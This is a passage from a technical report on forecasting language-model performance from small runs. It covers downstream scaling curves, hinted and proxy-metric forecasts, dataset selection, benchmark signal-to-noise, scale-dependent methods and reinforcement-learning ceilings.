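In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho examined the 46 tasks on which Gadre and colleagues had tested their models. They found that 18 of the tasks, or 39 percent, individually follow the kind of exponential curve that Gadre and colleagues had used for an average across tasks. On the other 28, as the loss improved, the score fell, changed direction, rose suddenly, showed no trend, or was too noisy.

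The study sorted tasks by the shape of their curves and did not forecast any scores, so 61 percent is not the share of forecasts that would fail. It counted sudden rises as irregular even though an S-shaped curve fitted them better, and the two-step method in the previous section uses such a curve. The largest model had only 6.9 billion parameters, so some tasks may have shown no trend because they were too hard for every model. The result is still a good reason to look at the data for each task before trusting a fitted curve.

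The relationship between loss and score also depends on which held-out text is used to measure the loss. The researchers compared models trained on C4, a collection of web pages, with models trained on RedPajama, a broader mixture that includes code. When they measured the loss on C4, both groups had the same HellaSwag score at a given loss. When they measured it on programming languages, the C4 models seemed much better at a given loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, the RedPajama models were ahead at a given loss on C4 but behind at a given loss on programming languages.

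A likely reason is that training on code lowers the loss on code more than the loss on everyday language. The two comparisons used the same scores but different losses. A team that picks the training dataset with the better score at a given loss could therefore make the opposite choice if it changed the held-out text.

Results can also differ between two studies that use the same tasks. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared results on ten tasks used by both Gadre and colleagues and the DataDecide project. The CommonsenseQA score changed direction in the study by Gadre and colleagues but followed a clean curve in DataDecide. The two studies used different architectures, prompts and numbers of answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in DataDecide because the project's models covered too narrow a range of losses.

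They left a third task, Social IQa, out of their analysis because one version of the testing software had an incorrect answer key.

Curves fitted to one family of models also transfer poorly to others. In their work on NeuNeu, Hu and colleagues fitted S-curves to one set of training runs and applied them to new ones. The error was about four times as large for models with different training data and architectures as for runs that differed only in random seed.

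### Scores that fall and then recover

OpenAI's report on GPT-4 describes a task called hindsight neglect, which came from a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. The model has to judge whether someone was right to take a bet, given the odds and the result. For example, a woman was wrong to take a bet with a 90 percent chance of losing $100 and a 10 percent chance of winning $10, even though she won.

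In one task, the prompt begins with solved examples in which every good bet wins and every bad bet loses. A model that judges bets only by their results can match all of these examples, but it will get the test question wrong. Accuracy fell from OpenAI's smallest models up to GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 got almost every question right. Anyone extending the trend would have predicted that GPT-4 would do worst. OpenAI gave the task as an example of a capability that remained hard to predict.

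A plausible explanation is that the smallest models mostly guess, medium-sized models learn the misleading pattern, and the largest models work out the odds. If so, a falling score is a sign that models are learning the misleading pattern but can't yet work out the odds.

The average score can also stay flat while scores on some questions fall. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* groups questions by difficulty. Scores on hard questions fall and then rise, while scores on easy questions rise, dip and then improve steadily. The invented test below, with equal numbers of easy and hard questions, shows the effect on the total score.

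| Model, from smallest to largest | Easy half | Hard half | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 25% | 27.5% |
| 2 | 40% | 15% | 27.5% |
| 3 | 35% | 20% | 27.5% |
| 4 | 60% | 35% | 47.5% |

The jump cannot be predicted from the whole-test score alone, but the scores on the two halves have been changing all along. This is another reason to group questions by difficulty before fitting a curve. The same paper advises against using only one method to predict a jump, because any method can give false alarms or miss a real one.

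### Measuring very small pass rates

If small models succeed very rarely, rather than never, a developer can measure their pass rates by sampling many more answers. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) sampled answers to each problem until one or two were right, up to a limit of about 100,000 attempts. It then calculated the pass rate by dividing right answers by attempts.

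They trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, and used those with up to 1.5 billion to predict the pass rate of the largest. They fitted the direct formula from the previous section, with the number of parameters in place of compute, both to the whole test and to each problem separately. For the separate fits, they used the loss on the correct answer to help with problems that the small models almost never solved.

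| Test | True pass rate | Forecast from one curve | Forecast from a curve for each problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first series | 5.990% | 6.550% | 5.987% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.279% | 5.191% | 4.402% |
| Date Understanding | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The first forecast for separate problems had a relative error of only 0.05 percent, but the one for Emoji Movie, where the model names a film from a row of emoji, was 19 percent too high. The results show that pass rates well below 1 percent can follow a regular curve, but the extrapolation factor was only about 2.6, so they don't show that the curve would hold over a factor of 100 or 1,000.

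Some tasks did not fit the formula even with this much sampling. On five of eight tasks that require a model to pick up an unusual pattern from examples, performance improved faster and faster as the models grew. On the other three, at least one of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts.

Hu, Liu and colleagues prove that if the success rate of each step in a problem follows this formula, having many steps should make improvement slow down, not accelerate. In that case, −ln of the overall pass rate is a sum of power laws. The steps that improve fastest soon stop mattering, and the one that improves slowest limits further progress. To explain the acceleration, they suggest that a model contains several mechanisms for solving the task, and that a faster-improving one takes over as the model grows. A curve with two such mechanisms fitted the data better, but it also had more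 constants to adjust, so the better fit is weak evidence for their explanation.

Dense sampling takes a lot of compute. At a pass rate of 1 in 100,000, a single success takes about 100,000 attempts on average, and an estimate based on one success is off by more than a factor of two about half the time. Averaging over many problems reduces this error. The method doesn't suit multiple-choice tests, where lucky guesses hide small improvements.

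### Fine-tuning small models to bring the jump forward

Snell and colleagues fine-tuned small models, which means they trained them further on the task itself. The fine-tuned models began to beat chance at a higher pretraining loss, and so earlier in pretraining, than models given only a few examples in the prompt. With more fine-tuning data, the jump in scores came even earlier. Researchers can measure how the jump moves as they reduce the data, then estimate where it would occur with almost no fine-tuning data.

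They describe the score as

score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

The score stays at B, the level of guessing, until the pretraining loss L drops to E, and then rises in a straight line as L falls further. For D fine-tuning examples, E is modelled as k · (log D)^α + C, and all the constants are fitted together. Reducing D to the few examples in an ordinary prompt then gives the loss at which a model should start to succeed without fine-tuning.

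The method takes fairly little compute because the models can be checkpoints from one pretraining run. Models of different sizes had similar scores when their pretraining losses were equal, even after fine-tuning. On MMLU, CommonsenseQA, GSM8K and CoLA (a test of grammar), the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the actual loss, and often much closer. In some cases, Snell and colleagues could predict the jump using models trained with a quarter of the compute needed to reach it.

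An error of 0.1 is large on this scale. In the first section's example, it corresponded to more than four times the compute, so it could be as large as the method's entire lead. The forecast also covers only the point where the score starts to rise. A developer can use it to tell that an ability is close, but not how good the larger model will be.

### Comparing a model with an expert's solution

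A model that can't solve a problem may still give a high probability to each step of a correct solution. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) use this to measure progress before the score changes. They run a solution written by a human expert or a stronger model through the model under test. At each token, they record measures such as whether the solution's token was among the model's five most probable. They combine ten such measures with eight ways of weighting the tokens to get 80 "proxy metrics". The test takes very little compute because the model doesn't have to generate any text.

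To test whether these metrics help with forecasting, they used checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. For each of ten multiple-choice tests, they fitted a curve relating accuracy to a proxy metric over the first 80,000 steps, then compared its prediction with the actual accuracy after 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as many. The average error was 2.4 points, versus 5.9 for a curve based on the loss on web text and 5.5 for one based on compute.

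The improvement was uneven. Predictions from the proxy metric were off by 0.3 points on HellaSwag, compared with 9.4 for predictions from the loss, but by 4.9 points on ARC-Easy, compared with 0.1. The proxy metric had the smallest error on only five of the ten tests. A forecast also requires predicting the proxy metric itself, which Patel and colleagues tested separately on six harder reasoning tests. When they predicted its value across about a fourfold increase in compute, the average error was 3 percent of the range the metric had covered during training.

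These forecasts all concern a single pretraining run, so they don't show whether the curves hold from small models to large ones. The researchers also didn't forecast accuracy on the hard reasoning tests, where flat scores are the bigger problem.

They tested ranking across a much larger gap in compute. Using very small models trained on 25 datasets, they predicted which of two datasets would give the better 1-billion-parameter model, and were right for more than 85 percent of pairs. The small models used about one hundred-thousandth of the larger model's compute. That accuracy came from the best of 80 metrics, so a team that has to choose a metric in advance should expect it to be somewhat lower.

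### Giving small models hints

Another way to get a measurable score from a small model is to make the test easier by a known amount. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) describes three methods for doing this. The first gives the model the beginning of a worked solution, and the second gives it the whole solution with some of the words hidden. The third combines the model's output with that of a stronger "teacher" model that has the solution in its prompt. In each case, a hint level H sets how much help the model gets, and H = 0 is the original test.

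The method works if a stronger hint has the same effect on the score as more compute. Suppose a model trained with 10¹⁹ FLOP gets the same score at a hint level of 0.75 as a model trained with 10²⁰ FLOP gets at 0.5. Then raising the hint level by 0.25 has the same effect as training with ten times the compute. If that holds at every hint level and amount of compute, the 10²⁰ FLOP model's score at a hint level of 0.75 is what a model trained with 10²³ FLOP would score with no hint.

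The formula that van Adrichem and colleagues fit is an S-curve with a minimum score F:

score = max(F, B + (A − B) / (1 + e^(−z))), where z = β₁ · log₁₀ C + β₂ · H + β₃

C is compute, and A and B are the upper and lower limits of the S-curve. The ratio β₂/β₁ is the exchange rate between hints and compute. After fitting the curve to small models at many hint levels, the researchers set H to zero to predict a larger model's score without hints.

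The main test used Delphi, a series of models trained with 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP. Without hints, every model below 10²² FLOP scored between 0.5 and 2 percent on GSM8K, while the largest scored 25.9 percent. The teacher method predicted the largest model's score to within 3 points using models of up to 10²⁰ FLOP. An ordinary S-curve fitted to the same models' scores without hints gave a prediction 13 points too low, and adding models of up to 10²² FLOP only reduced the error to 12 points.

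The forecast extrapolates by a factor of 1,000 from models that could barely do the task, far beyond what the other remedies have been shown to do for a score. It was also fairly stable, with an average error of 3.3 points and a maximum of 6.6 across nine choices of which models to include in the fit. But the result comes from one series of models and one benchmark, and was checked against only one model at 10²³ FLOP.

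The forecast also depended on training several copies of the small models with different random seeds. With only one copy for most model sizes, the average error rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points. The teacher must be much better at the task than the small models and divide text into the same tokens as they do.

Hints that only change the prompt are easier to use but less reliable for long-range forecasts. On Delphi, forecasts more than a factor of ten ahead were too low when based on hidden words and too high when based on partial solutions, so the researchers averaged the two. Across Delphi and four families of released models, the median error on GSM8K and two much harder tests was 4.3 points with hints and 21 without.

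The second figure partly reflects how badly an ordinary S-curve predicts when it has almost nothing to fit. When fitted to two small Qwen2.5 models that scored near zero, it predicted a score of almost 100 percent for a larger model that actually scored 12 percent. The average of the two hinted forecasts was off by 3 points.

All three kinds of hint need a correct worked solution to every problem. Van Adrichem and colleagues expect such solutions to become harder to get as models improve, because models will already be able to solve more of the problems that people can solve and explain.

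## Can small runs show which method is better?

Small runs identify the better of two training datasets about 80 percent of the time when the target run uses 50 times as much compute, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Some of the mistakes come from noisy benchmarks, and a team can reduce those easily. Others are harder to avoid, because the method that does worse in small runs can do better in the target run, or because the settings of the small runs happened to suit one method.

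### Choosing a dataset

Testing such decisions takes a lot of compute, because someone has to train the large models for the rejected options too. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) did this for 25 datasets in *DataDecide*, including well-known web collections and versions of them with different mixtures, filters and deduplication rules. For each dataset, they trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on 100 tokens per parameter and with three random seeds, for a total of 1,050 models. The 1-billion-parameter models were the targets.

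The 25 datasets form 300 pairs. In each pair, the winner is the dataset whose target models have the higher average score on ten multiple-choice tests. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs for which the predicted winner is correct.

Ranking the datasets by the scores of models with 150 million parameters gave a decision accuracy of about 80 percent. Each of these small runs used about 2 percent of the compute of a target run. Each tenfold increase in the small runs' compute raised decision accuracy by roughly the same amount. With equal compute, unfinished runs of larger models gave the same decision accuracy as finished runs of smaller ones.

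The researchers also tried eight kinds of scaling law. For each dataset, they fitted a curve to models of at least three sizes, extrapolated it to 1 billion parameters and compared the predicted scores. The best versions missed the true scores by about 3 points on average. None of the eight gave better decisions than ranking the datasets at a single model size with the same compute. A likely reason is that all 25 models of one size fall short of the target scores in much the same way, so most of that error cancels when they are compared. The fitted curves' errors differ from one dataset to another, so they don't cancel.

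Decision accuracy counts every pair of datasets equally, so misranking two with nearly equal scores lowers it as much as misranking two with very different scores. Datasets with nearly equal scores are also hard to rank with runs of any size. For some datasets, the scores of target runs that differed only in their random seed had a standard deviation of up to 2 points on most tests.

How well small runs predicted the better method varied widely between tests. Runs with 0.001 percent of the target's compute were informative about ARC-Easy, while on BoolQ only checkpoints from the target runs did better than guessing. Scoring the small models by the probability they gave to the right answer often helped. With this measure, runs with 0.01 percent of the target's compute predicted more than 80 percent of the winners on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two programming tests. It didn't help on two mathematics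 tests. Once the small runs had more than about 10 percent of the target's compute, the ordinary score tended to predict better.

The proxy metrics from the previous section, which compare a model with an expert's solution, do even better on the same datasets. Patel and colleagues estimate that ranking by benchmark scores takes about 10,000 times as much compute to match their decision accuracy.

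### Signal and noise in a benchmark

A test is useful for choosing between methods if it separates good models from bad ones by more than its scores vary by chance. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, turn this into a number that a team can calculate before making a decision:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / average score

noise = standard deviation of a run's last few checkpoints / their average score

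signal-to-noise ratio = signal / noise

The signal comes from a group of models trained with similar compute, such as one for each dataset. Suppose their scores on a test range from 30 to 36 percent, with an average of 33, and a single run's score has a standard deviation of 0.5 points over its last checkpoints. The signal is 6/33 = 0.18, the noise is 0.5/33 = 0.015, and the ratio of signal to noise is 12. If the scores spanned only 2 points and the standard deviation was 1 point, the ratio would be 2.

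Measuring noise from checkpoints requires no extra training. To check that it also captures other chance variation, the researchers trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters, varying the initial parameters in ten and the order of the data in the other ten. These runs differed most on the tests where scores also varied most between checkpoints.

Across benchmarks, the signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy, while signal alone and noise alone correlated little with it. HellaSwag has low noise, but its scores are close together. ARC-Challenge has scores that are far apart but noisy.

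The table compares the ordinary score with bits per byte, which is the task loss from the model ladder measured in bits. The ratios are for models with 1 billion parameters, and the decision accuracies show how accurately the order of those models can be predicted from models with 150 million parameters.

| Benchmark | Ratio, ordinary score | Ratio, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, ordinary score | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
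|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| ARC-Challenge | 6.6 | 44.8 | 83.3% | 95.0% |
| Social IQa | 5.5 | 48.0 | 55.0% | 80.0% |
| PIQA | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73.3% | 72.7% |
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0% | 76.7% |

Bits per byte improved decision accuracy on 90 percent of the 30 benchmarks. The ratio doesn't explain all of the improvement, since it hardly rose on HellaSwag, where decision accuracy rose by 21 points. The last column also reports an easier prediction than the column before it, because it uses bits per byte for the large models as well as the small ones. A team that cares about the share of GSM8K problems solved still has to assume that the dataset with the better bits per byte will produce a model that solves more of them. On mathematics, Magnusson and colleagues could use small models to predict the large models' probabilities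 but not their scores.

Two other remedies had smaller effects. Averaging each model's score over its last few checkpoints raised decision accuracy on the 30-benchmark average from 68.9 to 71.3 percent. Keeping only the 16 MMLU subjects with the highest ratios raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points, despite making the test much shorter. Many of the discarded subjects had faulty questions. Ten of the 20 subjects with the lowest ratios were also among the 20 in which at least 5 percent of questions contain errors.

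### When the curves cross

Better measurement doesn't help if the order of two methods really does change with scale. Suppose method A has an excess loss of x^(−0.05) and method B has 1.1 · x^(−0.06), where x is compute relative to the small run. At x = 1, B's excess loss is 10 percent higher. It falls slightly faster, though, and the two are equal when

x^0.01 = 1.1, so x = 1.1^100 ≈ 14,000

B is the better method only if the target run uses more than about 14,000 times the compute of the small run. If the exponents differ by g, the crossover is at 1.1^(1/g) times the small run's compute, so a small error in g moves it a lot.

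| Difference between the exponents | Crossover (small run = 1) | B's excess loss compared with A's at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | about 600 | 4% lower |
| 0.010 | about 14,000 | 0.3% higher |
| 0.005 | about 200 million | 5% higher |

A team planning a run at 10,000 times the compute should choose B in the first row, where B needs about half as much compute as A to reach the same loss. It should choose A in the last row, where A needs less than 40 percent as much as B.

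An error of 0.005 in an exponent is small by the standards of published fits. Fits to the Chinchilla experiments by Hoffmann et al. and Besiroglu et al. imply exponents of 0.154 and 0.178 for loss against compute, a gap of 0.024. The difference between two methods' exponents can be more certain than either exponent, because an error that affects both curves equally cancels. If, say, an overlong warmup harms one method's small runs more than the other's, the error won't fully cancel.

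A target run 50 times as large as the small run is a much easier case, since A wins in every row of the table. This helps to explain why ranking at one size worked fairly well in DataDecide, although it can never predict a crossover. Magnusson and colleagues take the 80 percent as a sign that crossovers were fairly uncommon between their small and target sizes. They also report that the datasets' trends often crossed, and that it was hard to tell true crossovers from noise. (Reinforcement-learning methods can cross over too, as the next section describes.)

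### Methods that gain with scale

The Transformer, the network design behind most current language models, was the biggest improvement of the past decade, but its advantage would have looked modest in a small enough run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared it with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The paper measured the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method reduces the compute needed to reach a given loss.

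The models had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters, and the researchers tuned the learning rate for each design. Excess loss fell with an exponent of 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for Transformers. When a method with exponent q replaces one with a smaller exponent p, the gain grows with compute as

gain ∝ C^(1 − p/q)

The gain grows as C^0.28, where C is compute, so it nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. It rose from 7.9 to 29 within the experiments. Extrapolation puts it at about 77 for the compute of leading models in 2017, when the Transformer appeared, and in the hundreds for those of 2023.

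Most of the other changes tested, such as newer activation functions and ways of encoding word order, helped by about the same factor at every size. A Transformer without four of the post-2017 changes had a scaling exponent of 0.089, close to the modern Transformer's 0.093. A careful comparison at one small size is enough to judge such a change. But the gains overlap. In a small model, the full set of changes from the LSTM to a modern Transformer gave a 7.9-fold gain, while multiplying the separately measured gains would give 21.7.

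Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives a similar pair of examples. Layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range, helps models of all sizes. Multi-query attention saves memory, which helps small models only a little but large models a great deal.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the changes together gave a 3,360-fold gain at 2023 levels of compute. On a logarithmic scale, they attribute 88 percent of this gain to two changes whose benefits depend on scale, the Transformer and the switch from Kaplan's to Chinchilla's split between parameters and data. The total is very uncertain for the same reason as the crossover in the example. Varying the measured difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by up to 25 percent either way, with the curves held in place at 10¹⁶ FLOP, gives totals from 485 to 35,860. The researchers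 also note that LSTMs might scale better with more thorough tuning.

They may have underestimated how many methods depend on scale, because they assumed that mixture-of-experts networks give a gain of 2 at any size. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two other studies in which this gain grows with compute. The studies disagree considerably about its size, with one estimating a gain of 7 at 10²² FLOP and the other a gain of 20 at only 10²⁰ FLOP.

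The methods that developers adopted are not a random sample of those they could have found. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past progress favoured large runs, but suggests that developers may have found methods that work best in large runs because they were scaling up. Gundlach and colleagues raise the related possibility that some methods make small models worse and large ones better. A team that drops every idea that fails in small runs would miss these methods.

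A statement such as "the new method is three times as efficient" is incomplete without the amount of compute at which the gain was measured. Davidson (2026) illustrates this with made-up numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* Mixture of experts might give an efficiency gain of 1.1× at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4× at 10²⁵ FLOP. A company that discovered the method in small runs and measured its benefit after scaling up would credit the algorithm with a gain that was partly due to the additional compute.

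His main example, also invented, is a company that trains one model in 2025 with 10²⁵ FLOP and another in 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and better algorithms. There are two ways to measure the improvement.

| Compute used for the comparison | Compute the 2025 algorithms would need to match it | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²⁵ (the 2026 model) | 10²⁶ | about 3.3 |
| 10²⁵ (the 2026 algorithms at the 2025 scale) | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 |

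The first number measures how much the company's new algorithms helped the model it trained, and the second measures how much they would have helped without additional compute. Davidson thinks companies measure progress every few months, so compute grows little between measurements and the two numbers stay fairly close. He doesn't have their data and asks companies to publish it. He wants to know whether AI could speed up its own development on a fixed stock of chips, which a later section covers.

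### Methods that fade with scale

Filtering a dataset down to its best examples can help a small run but harm a large one. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) tested this on image-caption pairs, ranked by how well the image and caption matched. With the smallest training budget, keeping the top 10 to 20 percent gave the best results, and keeping the top 40 percent gave the worst. As the budget grew up to twentyfold, the model had to repeat the small, clean dataset more often, and the benefit of using that dataset shrank quickly. For text, Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), which reports that not filtering at all is best with enough compute.

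The repetition formula from the section on loss shows how this can happen. Suppose a developer has 1 trillion tokens and could filter them down to the best 100 billion. A small run on 20 billion tokens repeats no data from either set, so the filtered text wins. A target run on 4 trillion tokens would make 40 passes over the filtered text or four over the full text. If r is 15, the 40 passes are equivalent to about 1.5 trillion new tokens, and the four passes to about 3.7 trillion. The small run does not reveal this difference. One remedy is to shrink the dataset along with the model, so that small runs repeat their data as often as the target run will. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) uses this approach.

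A training algorithm's advantage can also shrink as models get larger. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared 11 algorithms, including AdamW, the usual choice. The best alternatives were only modestly faster than AdamW, and their speedup shrank to 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion parameters. The ranking of the algorithms often changed during training, so early comparisons were misleading. Much of the larger speedup reported in earlier papers came from poor tuning of the algorithms being compared.

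*Tune the Baseline First* reports both effects for a change to how weight decay works in Muon, a newer algorithm. Most of the apparent gain came from a badly tuned baseline, but the small gain that remained grew with model size.

### Tuning can change the winner

Researchers who compare datasets usually train every small model with the same settings. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that this is unfair, because a company will tune the settings for whichever dataset it chooses. The best dataset is therefore the one that gives the best model after tuning.

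Researchers trained a model with 125 million parameters on DCLM, a filtered web collection, and on a version of it with stricter removal of duplicates. At one ordinary learning rate, DCLM gave lower loss and higher benchmark scores. At a slightly higher rate, the stricter version did better on both. Each dataset has its own best learning rate, so which one looks better can depend on the shared rate chosen. Batch size, weight decay and the number of tokens per parameter affected the rankings less.

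A simplified picture of one training update explains the reversal. The update changes the validation loss by about

−a · η + b · η²

where η is the learning rate, a measures how well the update's direction suits the validation text, and b reflects the curvature of the loss. Suppose dataset P has a = 1.0 and b = 2, and dataset Q has a = 0.9 and b = 1. At η = 0.01, P lowers the loss by 0.0098 and Q by 0.0089. At η = 0.2, P lowers it by 0.12 and Q by 0.14.

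The direct solution is to tune every small run separately and compare the best results, but this multiplies the number of runs. Wang and colleagues instead propose a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, so that the first term dominates. The small models learn less, but they rank in nearly the same order as after full tuning. The researchers prove a version of this for a much simpler type of model.

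They tested it on 23 datasets and tuned the larger target models separately for each one. With ordinary learning rates, the rank correlation between small and target models was below 0.75, where 1 means both put the datasets in the same order. With very low rates, it was above 0.92 for all three families of small models. If the scores follow a bell curve, correlations of 0.75 and 0.92 correspond to decision accuracies of about 78 and 88 percent. When a team tried only the top few datasets from a small-model ranking made at ordinary learning rates, the best of them could have a loss more than 0.25 higher than the best dataset overall.

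DataDecide used the same settings for every dataset at a given size, in both the small and target runs. Its 80 percent figure therefore measures how well small runs predict large runs that weren't tuned for each dataset, and Wang and colleagues criticise it for this. Their own target models had at most about 1 billion parameters, and no run repeated its data. When the small runs use a very low learning rate, the ranking mostly reflects how closely each dataset resembles the validation text, so teams need to choose that text carefully.

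### Judging a trend in practice

Leading companies test promising ideas on models of increasing size and look at the trend. Sholto Douglas, who worked at Google DeepMind at the time, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that researchers have long lists of ideas and that the hard part is deciding which to pursue. They spend much of their time working out why an idea stopped helping as they scaled it up. He said that some trends have held very well, but "you never actually know if the trend will hold", and a change that helps small models can harm large ones. Researchers decide whether to continue based partly on the fitted lines and partly on intuition about which changes will matter at full size.

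Douglas also gave this as a reason to keep training large models while research on small ones is still producing improvements. A team that works only at small scale can keep making its methods more efficient at that scale but end up with methods that don't work at full size, and it won't find out until it trains a large model.

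## Can reinforcement learning results be predicted early?

Developers can't tell early in a reinforcement learning run where it will level off, because curves with very different ceilings start out almost the same. They can predict the rest of a stable run well once it has made most of its gains.

Forecasts of reinforcement learning results matter more as the runs get larger. According to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between its o1 and o3 models. Loss on held-out text doesn't show what a model gains from this training, so developers track the pass rate instead.

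### A curve with a ceiling

In the usual setup, a program marks each attempt at a problem right or wrong. The pass rate can't go above 1, and in practice it often levels off well below that. Khatri and colleagues describe it with

R − R₀ = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the pass rate after compute C, and R₀ is the pass rate before training. A is the ceiling, so A − R₀ is the most the model can gain. C_mid is the midpoint, the compute at which the model has made half of that gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises around that point. Each combination of model and problem set has its own constants.

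Suppose a model starts at a pass rate of 0.20 and has a ceiling of 0.60, a midpoint of 1,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour) and a B of 1.5. Its pass rate is 0.21 after 100 GPU-hours, 0.40 after 1,000 and 0.59 after 10,000. The pass rate forms an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute.

Well past the midpoint, the formula is almost the same as

R = A − (A − R₀) · (C_mid/C)^B

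This is a power law that rises toward a ceiling, whereas the formula for pretraining loss falls toward a floor. The power law and the S-shaped curve differ in the early and middle parts of a run, which provide most of the data for a forecast. When Khatri and colleagues fitted the power law to the first half of their longest run, the estimated ceiling was 1.0. It dropped to 0.74 when they left out more of the early data. The S-shaped curve gave 0.645 both times, and 0.655 when they fitted it to the whole run. The power law has no slow start or midpoint, so it can match the steep middle of the curve only if its ceiling is too high.

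The S-curve's stability comes partly from how it was fitted. The fitting procedure tried ceilings from 0.45 to 0.80 in steps of 0.005, combined each with 100 possible midpoints, and found the best B for each pair. It could not have returned a ceiling of 1.0, but the fitted ceiling was well inside the range, so the limits probably made little difference to this run.

### The 100,000-hour test

The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total. In most of the experiments, the researchers took about 53,000 mathematics problems, set aside 1,000 for validation, and trained a model with 8 billion parameters on the rest. Every 100 training steps, the model made 16 attempts at each validation problem, and the average pass rate became one point on the curve.

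The fits exclude the first 1,500 GPU-hours, which is about one pass through the problems. During this period, the pass rate rises almost in a straight line, and less stable methods often behave irregularly. For the most stable runs, including these hours hardly changed the result.

They combined the best methods into a recipe called ScaleRL and tested how well its results could be extrapolated. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with the 8-billion-parameter model, then continued the run to 100,000. They also fitted the first 16,000 GPU-hours of a run with Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, and continued to 45,000. In both cases, the later pass rates closely followed the extended curve. Three repeats of a smaller ScaleRL run gave ceilings that varied by at most 0.015, so the researchers use ±0.02 as the margin of error for a ceiling.

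The extrapolation factors were only 2 and about 2.8, and both runs were far past their midpoints when the fit ended. The table shows how much of its total gain each model had made by then, calculated from the published constants. The last row is for the standard ScaleRL run, which the researchers fitted up to 8,000 GPU-hours and checked at 16,000.

| Run | Midpoint (GPU-hours) | End of the fit | Share of the gain made | End of the run | Share of the gain made |
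|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, longest run | 10,909 | 50,000 | 93% | 100,000 | 98% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4,242 | 16,000 | 90% | 45,000 | 98% |
| 8 billion parameters, standard run | 2,542 | 8,000 | 90% | 16,000 | 97% |

In the longest run, the pass rate rose by at most about 3 points between the end of the fit and the end of the run. For Scout, it rose by at most 6 points. A developer can still use these forecasts to see that another 50,000 GPU-hours will raise the pass rate very little. But predicting the last few points of a curve that is already flattening is much easier than predicting the whole rise from its beginning.

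### Why an early fit cannot find the ceiling

Suppose B is 1 and there are two possible runs. One gains 0.4 in total and has its midpoint at a compute of 10, while the other gains 0.6 and has its midpoint at 15.

| Compute | Gain so far, total 0.4 and midpoint 10 | Gain so far, total 0.6 and midpoint 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.036 | 0.038 |
| 2 | 0.067 | 0.071 |
| 10 | 0.200 | 0.240 |
| 100 | 0.364 | 0.522 |
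| 1,000 | 0.396 | 0.591 |

The gains differ by 0.004 at a compute of 2 and by 0.16 at a compute of 100. Sampling error could hide the smaller difference, because a pass rate measured from 16,000 attempts, as in the ScaleRL study, has a standard error of up to 0.004.

Far below the midpoint, the formula is close to

R − R₀ = (A − R₀) · (C/C_mid)^B

With B = 1, early data therefore show only the ratio of the total gain to the midpoint, which is 0.04 for both runs. A small gain that arrives soon looks the same as a large gain that arrives later. In a real fit B is also unknown, so even more curves match the data. Measuring the pass rate more precisely helps a little, but continuing the run past its midpoint helps much more.

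Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, ran into this problem with a Qwen3 model that has 14 billion parameters. They trained one copy on 48,000 mathematics problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They then fitted two formulas to each run's benchmark scores up to step 200. One was the S-curve from the ScaleRL study. The other was a straight line in the logarithm of compute, which has no ceiling:

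R = R₀ + b · log(C/C_ref)

Here b is the slope, and C_ref is the compute at which the line passes through the starting score. The two formulas were often nearly indistinguishable up to step 200. The researchers then continued both runs to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line. The run with added coding problems levelled off on most of the tests, and the straight line increasingly overestimated its scores. A good fit up to step 200 therefore did not show which formula would better predict each run.

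The fitted values also show which ceilings the data could determine. Cheng and colleagues fitted every S-curve twice, measuring compute once in GPU-hours and once in training steps. MATH500 and AIME 2024 test mathematics, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

| Training problems | Test | Score at step 200 | Ceiling, using GPU-hours | Ceiling, using steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | MATH500 | 87.4% | 100% | 100% |
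| Mathematics | AIME 2024 | 33.1% | 36.1% | 37.9% |
| Mathematics | LiveCodeBench | 35.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Mathematics and code | MATH500 | 88.3% | 90.4% | 90.9% |
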